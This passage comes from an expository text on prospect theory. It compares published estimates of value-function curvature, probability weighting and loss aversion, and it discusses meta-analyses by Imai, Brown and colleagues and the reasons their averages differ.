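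| Gonzalez and Wu | 10 | Certainty equivalents | Yes | 0.49 | s 0.44, δ 0.77 | 0.44 | – | – | – |
| Abdellaoui | 40 | Choices | Yes | 0.89 | γ⁺ 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.92 | γ⁻ 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Bruhin and colleagues, Zurich 2003 | 179 | Choice lists | Yes | 1.04 | s 0.48, δ 0.87 | 0.47 | 1.08 | s 0.49, δ 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Booij and colleagues | 1,935 | Matching | No | 0.86 | s 0.62, δ 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.83 | s 0.59, δ 1.02 | 0.51 |
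| l'Haridon and Vieider | 2,939 | Choice lists | Yes | 1 (assumed) | s 0.60, δ 0.91 | 0.48 | 1 (assumed) | s 0.64, δ 0.94 | 0.48 |

The parameter γ belongs to the 1992 weighting function, and s and δ belong to the linear-in-log-odds function, except in the last row, where they belong to Prelec's function and a higher δ lowers the curve. The weights of an even chance are calculated from each study's parameters so that the different formulas can be compared.

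The weights of an even chance agree much better than the exponents do. For gains, the weights lie between 0.39 and 0.48, while the exponents run from 0.22 to 1.04. Some of the agreement comes from the formulas, since the 1992 function cannot give an even chance a weight above one half. The choice of formula also changes the weight. When Abdellaoui fitted the linear-in-log-odds function to the same data, he obtained s = 0.60 and δ = 0.65 for gains, which lowers the weight of an even chance from 0.42 to 0.39.

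Curvature and weighting can compensate for each other, so comparing the predictions of each parameter set is more informative than comparing the parameters themselves. The next table gives the certainty equivalents calculated from each set for three probabilities of winning $100.

| Parameters from | 5% chance | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | $10 | $37 | $77 |
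| Camerer and Ho | $0.01 | $1 | $27 |
| Wu and Gonzalez | $1 | $21 | $74 |
| Gonzalez and Wu | $3 | $18 | $54 |
| Abdellaoui | $10 | $37 | $76 |
| Bruhin and colleagues, Zurich 2003 | $19 | $48 | $79 |
| Booij and colleagues | $8 | $38 | $80 |
| l'Haridon and Vieider | $17 | $48 | $86 |

Few people would sell an even chance of $100 for about $1. Camerer and Ho's exponent comes from a maximum-likelihood fit to choices, and it would be a mistake to use it to price gambles because such fits can push α down to match the pattern of errors, as the comparison of error rules showed. Only the three rows with exponents of 0.50 or less predict risk aversion for the 5% chance.

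### A sample of the Dutch population

Booij and colleagues based their estimates on a February 2006 survey of an internet panel that represents Dutch households. Participants answered 27 hypothetical questions, each asking for the amount or probability that would make two options equally attractive. The questions about amounts followed the trade-off method, with one chain of six answers for gains and another for losses. The questions about probabilities used those amounts, as in Abdellaoui's experiment. A random half of the participants saw amounts ten times larger.

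Booij and colleagues first estimated the exponents from the trade-off answers alone, then held them fixed while estimating the weighting functions. The exponents were 0.86 for gains and 0.83 for losses, close to the 1992 medians. Both were significantly below 1 but did not differ significantly from each other. The weighting functions had a sensitivity of about 0.6 for both gains and losses, and an elevation well below 1 for gains and almost exactly 1 for losses.

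The description "representative sample of 1,935 people" needs some qualification, because many participants gave inconsistent answers or none. The exponent is estimated from 814 people for gains and 690 for losses. The weighting functions are estimated from 366 people for gains and 272 for losses, or 14% of those who responded. Booij and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of people who were likely to drop out. This hardly changed the estimates, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they had recorded.

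Assuming that everyone has the same exponent lowered the estimates by almost a tenth. Booij and van de Kuilen had earlier fitted a power function to each person's answers in the same survey and got exponents of 0.94 for gains and 0.92 for losses.

In the representative Dutch sample, a person 50 years older than another had, on average, an exponent for gains about 0.15 higher and a sensitivity about 0.30 lower, so older people valued money more linearly but weighted probabilities less linearly. Higher education was not associated with either parameter. Women had a lower elevation for gains, though this difference was only weakly significant, and their sensitivity was not significantly lower. Bruhin and colleagues and l'Haridon and Vieider, by contrast, both found that women and men differed mainly in sensitivity.

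### Thirty countries

L'Haridon and Vieider gave 2,939 students choice lists for 28 gambles: 14 with gains, 13 with losses and one with both. They converted the payments into local currencies at equal purchasing power, and the largest prize was worth €30. The probabilities were multiples of one eighth.

They assumed that the value function was linear for both gains and losses, because curvature and weighting are hard to separate when each person gives few, noisy answers. For a gamble between x and y with certainty equivalent c, the weight is then simply

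w(p) = (c − y) / (x − y)

Their weighting parameters therefore include the effect of any curvature in the students' value functions. If the students' exponent had been 0.88, their answers to one-prize gambles would imply a δ of 0.80 instead of 0.91, and the weight of an even chance would be 0.53 instead of 0.48. The 30-country study is excellent evidence on sensitivity but doesn't provide an estimate of curvature to compare with 0.88.

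Sensitivity for gains was below 0.9 in all 30 countries and at least 0.5 in nearly all of them. The results for losses were less regular, ranging from almost linear weighting in Guatemala to extreme insensitivity in Cambodia and Nigeria. The height of the curve for gains varied with national income. Students in the United States, Germany and Australia were the most pessimistic, and those in Ethiopia, Peru, Nicaragua and Nigeria were the least. The regression implies that a country ten times poorer than the United States, but otherwise comparable, would have an s lower by 0.13 and a Prelec δ lower by 0.15. A 12.5% chance of winning would have a weight of about 0.25 in that country and 0.17 in the United States.

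L'Haridon and Vieider conclude that the general form of prospect theory holds everywhere, but a "typical" set of parameters does not. In some countries the probability weighting curve crosses the diagonal well above one half, rather than near one third, as the 1992 medians imply. They considered whether students in poor countries might be unusual because they come from richer families, but a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, tested with the same type of task, had risk attitudes similar to those of the Ethiopian students.

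A person's country is still a poor predictor of their probability weighting. Differences between countries accounted for a little over 30% of the variation in people's sensitivity, 13% of the variation in δ for gains and 6% for losses. L'Haridon and Vieider estimate that 82% of the students had a sensitivity below 1 for gains and 76% for losses, and that only about one in eight was within 0.1 of perfect sensitivity.

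### Putting 812 estimates on one scale

Averaging exponents across different sets of studies can exaggerate the difference between gains and losses. In the list that Booij and colleagues compiled, the 14 exponents for gains average 0.69 and the 12 for losses average 0.86, which suggests that people value losses much more linearly than gains. But three of the lowest exponents for gains (0.22, 0.49 and 0.50) come from studies with no estimate for losses. In the 11 studies that estimated both, the averages are 0.77 and 0.85, and the gap is less than half as large.

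Imai and colleagues tried to include every study that estimates probability weighting. They collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. About 80% of the estimates come from university samples and 60% from Europe. They left out estimates of loss aversion (λ), which another meta-analysis covers. They also left out models that apply the weighting function to each probability separately, and so excluded Camerer and Ho's estimates.

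Before averaging the estimates, they had to make the formulas comparable. For curvature they used 1 − α, called the coefficient of relative risk aversion because under expected utility it fully measures a person's risk aversion. In prospect theory it measures only the part due to the value function. They couldn't convert exponential functions reliably, since the conversion depends on the size of the stakes, so the model estimates a separate average for those functions.

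For probability weighting they took the linear-in-log-odds function, which accounts for 24.5% of the estimates, as the standard:

- For Prelec's two-parameter function (27.0%), they kept s unchanged and used 1/δ as the elevation.
- For Prelec's one-parameter function (12.6%), they kept s and recorded no elevation.
- For the 1992 function (34.6%), which cannot be converted into the others, they treated γ as a sensitivity and recorded no elevation.

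The rule for converting Prelec's two-parameter function is rough. Booij and colleagues fitted both this function and the linear-in-log-odds form to the same answers and found nearly identical curves. For gains, the linear-in-log-odds elevation was 0.77 and Prelec's δ was 1.05. The rule would turn 1.05 into an elevation of 0.95, which is close to neutral, instead of about 0.77. The gap arises because δ = 1 gives an even chance a weight of 0.50 in the linear-in-log-odds form but 0.46 in Prelec's function with s = 0.68. If the rule caused a large bias overall, converted elevations should be higher on average than directly estimated ones. Imai and colleagues found a difference of only −0.01, so the rule may do little harm on average, or studies that use Prelec's function may tend to find lower curves, which would offset the bias.

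### The joint model

Imai and colleagues estimated the three parameters together, rather than averaging each one separately, because the parameters trade off against each other within each study. They used a Bayesian model with two levels. At the lower level, a study's reported parameters equal its true parameters plus random error, and the reported standard errors give the size of that error. At the upper level, the true parameters come from a common distribution with a mean, spread and correlations. The mean can depend on features of the study, such as whether it concerns gains or losses.

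Many papers leave out information this model uses. Standard errors are missing for 113 of the 812 estimates, including those from 1992. Imai and colleagues treated the missing errors as unknowns and predicted them from the sample size, the method and the relationships between standard errors in other papers. Only 372 estimates include curvature, sensitivity and elevation. The others contribute to the averages of the parameters they report.

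The model pulls imprecise estimates towards the average, as hierarchical estimation does with individuals. Suppose that true sensitivities vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.13, roughly what the results imply, and that a study reports a sensitivity of 1.3. The model's estimate is 0.78 if the study's standard error is 0.3, and 1.22 if it is 0.05. In the actual data, 7.7% of the reported sensitivities were above 1, which would mean that people exaggerate differences between intermediate probabilities. These estimates were so imprecise that the model moved all of them below 1.

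### The averages

The table gives the averages, with the intervals that contain the true average with a probability of 95%.

| Parameter | Average | 95% interval | 1992 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion, gains | 0.33 (α = 0.67) | 0.31 to 0.36 | 0.12 (α = 0.88) |
| Relative risk aversion, losses | 0.29 (β = 0.71) | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.12 (β = 0.88) |
| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.70 | γ⁺ 0.61, γ⁻ 0.69 |
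| Elevation | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.02 | none |

The typical value function is therefore considerably more curved than the 1992 function, and the typical weighting function is slightly less curved. An elevation of about 1 means that, on average, people are neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

Value functions are slightly straighter for losses than for gains. Among estimates that cover both domains, sensitivity to probability is higher for losses in 136 cases and lower in 50, so the 1992 estimates of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses differ in the typical direction. Every study on Booij and colleagues' shorter list that estimated elevation for both domains found it higher for losses, which implies pessimism about both gains and losses. But in the 109 pairs that Imai and colleagues collected, elevation averages 1.09 for gains and 1.13 for losses, and the difference is not statistically significant.

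Journals may prefer estimates that resemble the famous ones, so Imai and colleagues checked whether imprecise studies report systematically higher or lower values than precise ones, a common sign of selective publication. They found no such pattern for curvature. For sensitivity, it appeared only when they kept the most extreme 1% of estimates, and the imprecise studies then reported higher values, which imply less of the distortion that prospect theory is known for. The pattern was clear for elevation, but they suggest that it may arise because elevation can be very high but cannot fall below zero.

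*Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), a newer working-paper version of the same meta-analysis, uses the same 812 estimates. It puts more emphasis on how much the studies differ, how little of this variation their recorded features explain, and how much the measurement method matters.

### What the next study is likely to find

The narrow intervals in the table describe the average of all studies, not the range in which a new study's result will fall. To estimate that range, Imai and colleagues calculate predictive distributions, which include the differences between studies. In a new study of gains with a power function, the value function has a 95.4% probability of being concave, and sensitivity has a 99.2% probability of being below 1. Elevation could easily fall on either side of 1.

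If these distributions are roughly normal, their standard deviations are about 0.20 for the exponent and 0.13 for sensitivity. About 95% of new studies would then report an exponent between 0.28 and 1.06 and a sensitivity between 0.42 and 0.94. The 1992 exponent of 0.88 is well within the range for exponents, and about one study in seven would report a higher one.

Knowing more about a study narrows the range only slightly. Imai and colleagues recorded each study's formulas, measurement method, type of participants, continent, rewards and other features. Together these explain 49.5% of the variance between studies in curvature, 21.5% in sensitivity and 20.9% in elevation. Accounting for them therefore reduces the standard deviation by about 29% for curvature and only 11% for the other two. The measurement method is the strongest single predictor.

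Insensitivity to probability is therefore the most general finding in this literature. It appears in nearly all studies, in every country that l'Haridon and Vieider tested, and in about four fifths of their students. But this evidence comes from experiments in which people are told the probabilities. When people learn the probabilities by sampling outcomes, many studies find the opposite pattern, and Imai and colleagues did not include those studies. Imai and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Ryan Oprea removed the risk but kept the problems equally complex, and people were insensitive in the same way. The parameter may therefore partly measure how people deal with complicated problems, with or without risk.

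### What the averages imply for a $100 gamble

The following table compares certainty equivalents calculated from the 1992 medians with those calculated from the averages for gains, α = 0.67, s = 0.68 and δ = 0.98. The averages combine estimates from several weighting functions, so the table shows results for three interpretations of them. The Prelec row uses 1/0.98 for δ, and the last row uses 0.68 as the γ⁺ of the 1992 function.

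| Parameters | Weights of 5%, 50% and 95% | 5% chance of $100 | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 medians | 0.13, 0.42, 0.79 | $10 | $37 | $77 |
| Averages, linear in log odds | 0.12, 0.49, 0.88 | $4 | $35 | $82 |
| Averages, Prelec | 0.12, 0.45, 0.87 | $4 | $31 | $82 |
| Averages, 1992 function | 0.11, 0.45, 0.84 | $4 | $30 | $78 |

With the linear-in-log-odds function, the two sets of parameters give nearly the same certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100, although every parameter is different. The certainty equivalent is $100 × w(p)^(1/α), and the differences largely cancel because the averages give the even chance a higher weight, 0.49 against 0.42, but also raise it to a higher power, 1.49 against 1.14. Combining the 1992 exponent with the average weighting function would give $45, and the reverse combination would give $27. An exponent from one source is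 therefore not compatible with a weighting function from another, even if both are good estimates.

At 5% the differences do not cancel, because the two weights are almost the same and greater curvature lowers the certainty equivalent much more when the weight is small. Using α = 0.67 with the 1992 weighting function lowers it from $10 to less than $5. At 95% the weight is close to 1, so curvature matters little and the higher average weight raises the certainty equivalent.

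The figure of $4 is below the expected value of $5, so a person with the average parameters is risk averse for an unlikely gain, contrary to the fourfold pattern. This is also true at smaller probabilities. When p is very small, the linear-in-log-odds weight is close to δp^s, and the person is risk seeking only if this exceeds p^α. It never does, because s is slightly above α and δ is slightly below 1. This person would turn down every fair bet on a single prize, however unlikely the prize, despite overweighting small probabilities. For losses, the averages give a 5% chance of losing $100 a certainty equivalent of −$4.90, which is almost risk neutral, compared with −$8 under the 1992 medians. The averages still fit the fourfold pattern for likely outcomes, since a 95% chance of $100 is worth $82 for a gain and −$83 for a loss.

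But the prediction for the 5% chance is close to the boundary between risk aversion and risk seeking, and small changes in the parameters can reverse it. It rises to $5.05 if each parameter is set to the end of its 95% interval that most favours risk seeking (α = 0.69, s = 0.66, δ = 1.02). Differences between studies also matter, because the prediction from average parameters is not the average of the studies' predictions. Suppose four studies have an elevation of 0.98 and cover all four combinations of an exponent of 0.47 or 0.87 and a sensitivity of 0.55 or 0.81, which are one standard deviation either side of the averages. Their predictions for the 5% chance are $0.50, $2.10, $5.70 and $12.40, which average about $5.20. Two of the four predictions imply risk seeking, and so does their average, although the average parameters imply risk aversion.

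The three averages do not all come from the same set of studies. The average elevation uses only the 429 estimates from weighting functions with a separate elevation parameter, while the average exponent also includes studies that used the 1992 function. An exponent estimated with one weighting function may be too low or too high for use with another.

Direct measurements, including the 1992 answers and Kachelmeier and Shehata's experiment in China, support the risk seeking that the averages do not reproduce. Students in the 30-country data were on average risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk averse for unlikely losses.

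## How large is loss aversion?

The two main meta-analyses of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, put its average at 1.955 and 1.31. The estimates differ partly because the meta-analyses use different data and partly because researchers use "loss-aversion coefficient" for several different quantities.

### Several quantities with one name

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky defined loss aversion as a property of the value function: a loss of any size hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases, so −v(−x) is greater than v(x). This gives no single number, and later researchers constructed one in different ways:

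- The 1992 λ is −v(−1)/v(1), the ratio of the two values at one unit of money.
- Others calculate −v(−x)/v(x) for many amounts and take the mean or median.
- Others compare slopes instead of values. They divide the steepness of v at a loss by its steepness at an equal gain, again for many amounts.
- Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker proposed in 2005 to compare the slopes just below and just above zero, where v has a kink.
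- The strictest definitions require v to be steeper at *every* loss than at *any* gain, so they divide the smallest slope for losses by the largest slope for gains.

With a power value function and α = β, all of these measures except the strict ratio equal λ. The strict ratio depends on the range of amounts considered. With the 1992 medians, it is 1.71 for amounts between $10 and $100 and 0.98 for amounts between $1 and $1,000. The second figure is below 1 because the value function is flatter at a loss of $1,000 than at a gain of $1.

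Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, compared the definitions on the same 48 people, using hypothetical losses of up to 100,000 French francs (about €15,000). As in the midweight method, they first found the probability to which each person gave a weight of one half. With that probability, they found amounts halfway in value between others, and so traced v for gains and for losses. They then used a mixed gamble to find a gain as good as a particular loss was bad, which connected the two curves. The strict ratios in the table use the second smallest and second largest observations, to allow for errors.

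| Definition | People loss averse | People with the opposite pattern | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of values at equal amounts | 39 | 8 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Ratio of slopes at equal amounts | 30 | 6 | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Ratio of slopes at zero | 35 | 12 | 2.54 | 8.27 |
| Strict ratio of values per franc | 15 | 2 | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| Strict ratio of slopes | 13 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The same answers therefore yield median coefficients from 0.43 to 2.54. Of these coefficients, the ratio of slopes at zero varies most between people, with a standard deviation of 15. This is because nobody can observe a slope at zero, so Abdellaoui and colleagues approximated it with the smallest amounts they had measured, where a small error in an answer has a large effect on the ratio.

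As with the 1992 coin tosses, the ratio of amounts is higher than the ratio of values. The median gain that offset a loss was about 1.93 times as large as the loss, but with exponents of about 0.75, a gain that size has only about 1.6 times the value of a gain equal to the loss.

### Why λ needs equal exponents

Kpegli and colleagues describe how λ depends on the currency unit, and the effect can be large. Suppose that α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and λ = 2.25 with amounts in dollars. Recording the same choices in cents changes λ to 2.25 × 100^(0.8−0.9), or about 1.42. λ falls because it is the ratio of a loss's value to an equal gain's at one unit of currency, and here that ratio grows with the amount.

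| Amount | Loss value divided by gain value |
|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1.42 |
| $1 | 2.25 |
| $100 | 3.57 |
| $1,000 | 4.49 |

Almost no experiments use stakes of $1, so λ is an extrapolation to an amount that the participants never saw. Comparing the slopes for losses and gains at zero doesn't help because, as Harrison and Swarthout note, with power functions the ratio of the loss slope to the gain slope is zero if α is below β and infinite if α is above β.

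λ is also hard to estimate when α and β are allowed to differ. According to Harrison and Swarthout, when Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers simulated choices from the 1992 medians and tried to recover them, the estimate of λ was too low and the estimate of α was far below that of β, although the true exponents were equal. Nilsson and his co-workers explain that the theory can produce loss aversion either by multiplying losses by a large λ or by making the value of gains flatten faster than the value of losses.

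A smaller α can produce choices similar to those produced by a larger λ. With the 1992 weighting functions, a person with α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 needs a possible gain of $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, and so does a person with α = 0.75, β = 0.88 and λ = 1.08. For a loss of $50, the first person needs $137 and the second $122. For a loss of $150, they need $411 and $441. Noisy choices will not reliably distinguish between them, although the first has a λ of more than 2 and the second has almost no loss aversion by the 1992 definition.

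Nilsson and his colleagues therefore also estimated the model with α = β. With this restriction, λ was 1.02 for 30 people who had each made 180 choices, so unequal exponents did not cause the low estimate in this case. The incentives may have contributed, since participants gained or lost only 5% of the stated amounts.

Setting α = β solves the currency problem but can misdescribe individuals. Abdellaoui and colleagues applied each person's exponent for gains to losses as well. The median coefficients hardly changed, but 16 of the 48 people changed classification under the ratio of values.

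Probability weighting can also produce some of the behavior usually attributed to λ. If an even chance has more weight for losses than for gains, a person with λ = 1 and no curvature will still refuse a fair coin toss. Ulrich Schmidt and Horst Zank call this probabilistic loss aversion. With the weights that Booij and colleagues estimated for an even chance, 0.44 for gains and 0.51 for losses, such a person would demand a possible gain of $116 to risk losing $100. A researcher who assumed equal weights would attribute the extra $16 to λ.

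### The average of 607 estimates

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles from 1992 to 2017. The average is 1.955, with a 95% credible interval of 1.820 to 2.102, which excludes both 1 and the 1992 median of 2.25.

The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), covers every empirical paper the team could find that estimated a coefficient of loss aversion. Most of the studies are experiments, but some use share prices, television game shows or surveys about transport. Many other papers compare what people would pay for an object with what they would accept to give it up. Brown and colleagues included these only if the original researchers had used the gap to estimate λ, because they did not want to impose their own assumptions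 on other people's data.

The reported size of loss aversion, λ, depends heavily on how a paper summarizes its data. Some papers fit one λ to all participants' choices, while others estimate a λ for each person and report the mean or the median.

| Type of estimate | Number | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One λ for everybody | 286 | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| Mean of individual estimates | 159 | 2.95 | 2.18 |
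| Median of individual estimates | 162 | 1.83 | 1.80 |

A few people with very large estimates of λ can raise the mean without affecting the median. In the 85 cases where a paper gives both, the means average 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Comparing two published values of λ can therefore mislead if one is a mean and the other is a median.

The average also depends on the statistical model. Brown and colleagues got 1.81 when they treated the 607 estimates as independent and normally distributed. But two of the papers contributed 53 estimates each, and the distribution has a long right tail. Their preferred model, which gives an average of 1.955, groups estimates by paper and assumes that the true values for different papers follow a log-normal distribution, which has only positive values and is skewed to the right.

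Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation of λ between papers at about 0.74. If λ is log-normally distributed across papers, its median is lower than its average, at about 1.83, and 95% of papers have a λ between roughly 0.9 and 3.8. About one paper in twenty would have a λ below 1, and more than one in four would have a λ above the 1992 median of 2.25. The 1992 median is therefore too high as an average but ordinary as the result of one study.

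Recorded features of the studies explain only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Estimates of loss aversion were higher in field experiments than in laboratory experiments, and higher in samples of the general population than in samples of students. The formula used for the value function made little difference to the estimates.

A weakness of the analysis is that Brown and colleagues had to approximate or impute 192 of the 607 standard errors, including the one for the 1992 estimate. For 64 of these they used the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the individual estimates. Their online appendix gives the formula as 1.35 × IQR/√n, but it should divide by 1.35, because the interquartile range of a normal distribution is 1.35 times its standard deviation. If they used the formula as printed, these standard errors are too large by a factor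 of 1.8 and the estimates get too little weight. The effect on the average is probably small, because these are only about a tenth of the estimates and Brown and colleagues reached similar conclusions without the approximated and imputed errors.

### Why another meta-analysis found 1.31

Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reported an average λ of 1.31 in 2018. According to Brown and colleagues, the analysis covered only published experiments with mixed gambles whose original choice data were still available, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. Walasek and his co-workers ignored the published values of λ and fitted one model, with a power function and α = β, to every dataset. They excluded studies in which each question depended on earlier answers, because they worried that this would distort a maximum-likelihood fit.

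This approach makes the estimates comparable because every λ has the same definition and comes from the same formulas, so researchers' modelling choices cannot cause differences between studies. In the larger collection, 15% of the estimates do not follow the standard definition, and the studies use many different value functions and error rules. Of the 302 estimates based on a power function, only 190 assume equal exponents, according to the working paper. The other 112 depend to some extent on the unit of money.

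But Walasek and his co-workers used only 17 articles, and their requirement for raw data may favour some kinds of study over others. The excluded studies include those with chained questions, such as the method of Abdellaoui and colleagues, which need no formula for the value function. If the common model is wrong, the same error affects all 19 estimates. Brown and colleagues call the restrictions "rather strict" and point out that the estimates still varied a lot between studies.

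Part of the gap may come from the type of estimate. The larger collection includes 286 estimates made by fitting one λ to all participants. Their most common value is about 1.36, close to the other meta-analysis's 1.31, but a long tail of large values raises their average. For medians of individual estimates, the most common value is about 1.89. The two meta-analyses may therefore have fairly similar typical results for models fitted to pooled choices, and differ mainly in how many other kinds of evidence they include.

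An earlier meta-analysis produced estimates between the two. Nico Neumann and Ulf Böckenholt combined 109 estimates of loss aversion from 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands. They obtained 1.49 with a basic model and 1.73 after accounting for differences between the studies. These choices did not involve gambles, so this is only indirect evidence about λ in prospect theory.

### Does selective publication inflate λ?

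Large estimates of λ tend to have large standard errors, and many of the most precise estimates lie close to 1. This pattern is the usual sign of selective publication, and we would expect it if journals preferred evidence of loss aversion.

Brown and colleagues considered but rejected the possibility that the true λ is between 0.8 and 1 and that selection produced all the higher estimates. Their main reason is that λ cannot be negative and has a skewed distribution, so small values will have small standard errors even without selection. For example, if every study measures λ with an error of 20%, the standard error is 0.2 when λ is 1 and 0.6 when λ is 3. They also found that the cluster of precise, low estimates appears only among papers that report standard errors, and journals are unlikely to select on λ only in those papers.

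Brown and colleagues also compared published papers with the 20 that were unpublished when they collected the data. The average λ in the unpublished papers was about 0.27 lower, at roughly 1.7, though the difference was not statistically significant. They treat 1.7 as a lower bound, because the true average should lie between the published and unpublished ones. That bound holds only if results that nobody wrote up resemble those in working papers. Researchers who found no loss aversion may have abandoned the project before that stage, so the true average could be below 1.7. But selection would have to be very strong to bring the true average down to 1, since 95% of the estimates with standard errors are at or above 1, and three quarters of these differ significantly from 1.

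### Single studies with lower values

Booij and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.6 from their survey of the Dutch population, using the 1992 definition. Since their exponents for gains and losses were almost equal, the currency unit hardly affects this figure. The survey's hypothetical questions and many unusable answers weaken this estimate as much as they do the exponents. Women and less educated people were more loss averse, which Booij and colleagues say explains much of these groups' greater risk aversion. Researchers who estimate only curvature would probably mistake this for a difference in how people value money.

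Harrison and Swarthout gave 177 undergraduates 100 choices between gambles, of which 16 involved only losses and 16 mixed gambles. They paid for one choice drawn at random and covered losses with money they gave the students at the start. The pooled estimate of λ was 1.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 1.54. Among another 58 students, who had first earned $80 by answering quiz questions, the estimate was 1.76. This suggests that people mind losing money more when they have earned it.

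However, the exponents in the first sample were 0.79 for gains and 0.94 for losses, and when the exponents differ, λ is the ratio of the value of a loss to that of an equal gain only at a stake of $1. At $35, a typical amount in the experiment, a loss counted 2.3 times as much as an equal gain. In the second sample the loss exponent was 0.77, and if the gain exponent was still 0.79, the ratio at $35 was only about 1.6. At the stakes the students faced, then, loss aversion may have been as strong in the first sample as the 1992 medians imply, and weaker in the second, even though λ rose from 1.34 to 1.76.

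Harrison and Swarthout's other finding challenges loss aversion more seriously. They classified most students individually as following expected utility or rank-dependent utility, which distorts probabilities but treats gains and losses alike. They conclude that these students added the initial payment to the outcomes, so that someone who received $35 and then lost $35 saw the result as ending up with nothing. In that case the gambles contained no losses from the student's point of view, and λ has no meaning. However, they assigned people to prospect theory only when it fit significantly better than the alternatives. With 32 choices per person involving losses, many mildly loss-averse people would fail that test. In the sample that earned its money, more people followed prospect theory.

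Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles*, found no loss aversion even though every one of their gambles could lead to a loss. They asked 109 students in Zurich to accept or reject 30 gambles in three sets of ten. They announced the money for covering losses by email a week in advance, to discourage students from treating it as a windfall. The next table gives the gambles for the lower of two levels of stakes, the average number students accepted, and the number a person with the 1992 median parameters would accept.

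| Set of ten gambles | Expected-value maximizer | 1992 medians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 20 to 65 francs, otherwise win 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 50% chance of winning 6 francs, otherwise lose 1 to 10 | 5 | 2 | 5.27 |
| 10% chance of winning 25 to 70 francs, otherwise lose 5 | 5 | 2 | 6.94 |

An expected-value maximizer would be indifferent about a sixth gamble in each set. The students disliked unlikely large losses and liked unlikely large gains, as probability weighting predicts, but accepted even chances almost as an expected-value maximizer would. This pattern is visible without fitting any model. Santos-Pinto and colleagues' mixture model classed half of the students as expected-utility maximizers. Among the other half, λ was statistically indistinguishable from 1 in the simpler version of prospect theory, and slightly below 1 when the weighting functions for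 gains and losses could differ.

This is strong evidence that loss aversion can be absent in an experiment with real payments. It is less informative about people in general, because the sample was small, the money still came from the experimenters, and the design may have encouraged students to accept about half of the gambles.

### The range of gains and losses

In the second set above, the gambles change from favourable to unfavourable at the middle of the list. A student who tends to stop halfway, whatever the amounts, will accept five gambles and refuse to risk 6 francs to win 6. If v is linear and even chances have equal weight for gains and losses, this student's λ appears to be about 1.1. If the losses had run from 0.50 to 5 francs instead, the same student's λ would have appeared to be about 2.2.

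Walasek and Stewart had argued in 2015 that this kind of context effect can create loss aversion or remove it. Their theory is that people judge an amount by how it ranks among other amounts they have seen. If the gains in an experiment are spread evenly up to $40 and the losses up to $20, a gain of $20 ranks as high among the gains as a loss of $10 does among the losses. A person who accepts a 50-50 bet whenever the gain ranks higher than the loss will then require a gain of more than twice the loss. If both ranges go up to $20, the same person will accept any favourable bet. If gains go up to $20 and losses up to $40, the person will accept any gain of more than half the loss. When Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges, they found loss aversion, neutrality and the reverse of loss aversion.

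Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had faced different gambles. A model that is slightly wrong can give a different λ for each set of gambles even if people's preferences are the same. They argued that a fair test should compare only the gambles all groups had seen, and that these gave no evidence that loss aversion disappeared. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart replied that the range did affect whether people accepted mixed gambles, and that estimates of λ do not reliably measure loss aversion.

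On both sides' accounts, a λ from an accept-or-reject task depends on the range of gains and losses offered, either because the range changes people's preferences or because it changes how well the model fits. Researchers should therefore report the range alongside λ. A λ of 2 from an experiment in which the range of gains was twice that of losses is weaker evidence of loss aversion than the same λ from one with equal ranges.

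### The size of the stakes

With a power function and equal exponents, λ is the same at all stakes. Direct measurements suggest this is a reasonable approximation. In the data of Abdellaoui and colleagues, the median ratio of values fell from 1.97 to 1.69 as the amounts grew, but the ratio of slopes showed no trend. Booij and van de Kuilen analysed the Dutch survey without assuming a formula and obtained 1.79 and 1.74 for two groups whose stakes differed by a factor of ten. Doubling the stakes had no significant effect on how many gambles the Zurich students accepted. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon also found that loss aversion was robust to stake size.

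λ may therefore decline moderately as stakes rise, but this decline would be small compared with the differences in λ between definitions and methods. These measurements do not show what happens when people can lose large amounts of their own money, because the largest stakes were hypothetical and experimenters usually cover real losses.

### What range can a careful user defend?

For the average person choosing between gambles with moderate amounts of money, the evidence supports a λ between about 1.3 and 2.1. The bottom of this range is the lower meta-analytic average, and the top is the upper end of the interval around the higher one. The lower half is plausible if many of the larger estimates reflect selection or unsuitable models, and the upper half is plausible if formula-free measurements are more trustworthy than model fits to pooled choices. About 1.8 is a defensible single estimate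 because it is close to the median paper in the larger meta-analysis and to the medians of individual estimates. The 1992 median of 2.25 is better suited to checking how results change with stronger loss aversion. Models of individuals also need some people with a λ below 1, since 8 of Abdellaoui and colleagues' 48 participants showed the reverse of loss aversion even under the definition that classified the most people as loss averse.

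Predictions depend considerably on both λ and the other parameters. The table gives the gain needed to make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, first with the 1992 values for those parameters and then with no curvature or probability weighting.

| λ | Gain demanded, other parameters from 1992 | Gain demanded, no curvature or weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | $148 | $131 |
| 1.80 | $213 | $180 |
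| 1.955 | $234 | $196 |
| 2.25 | $274 | $225 |

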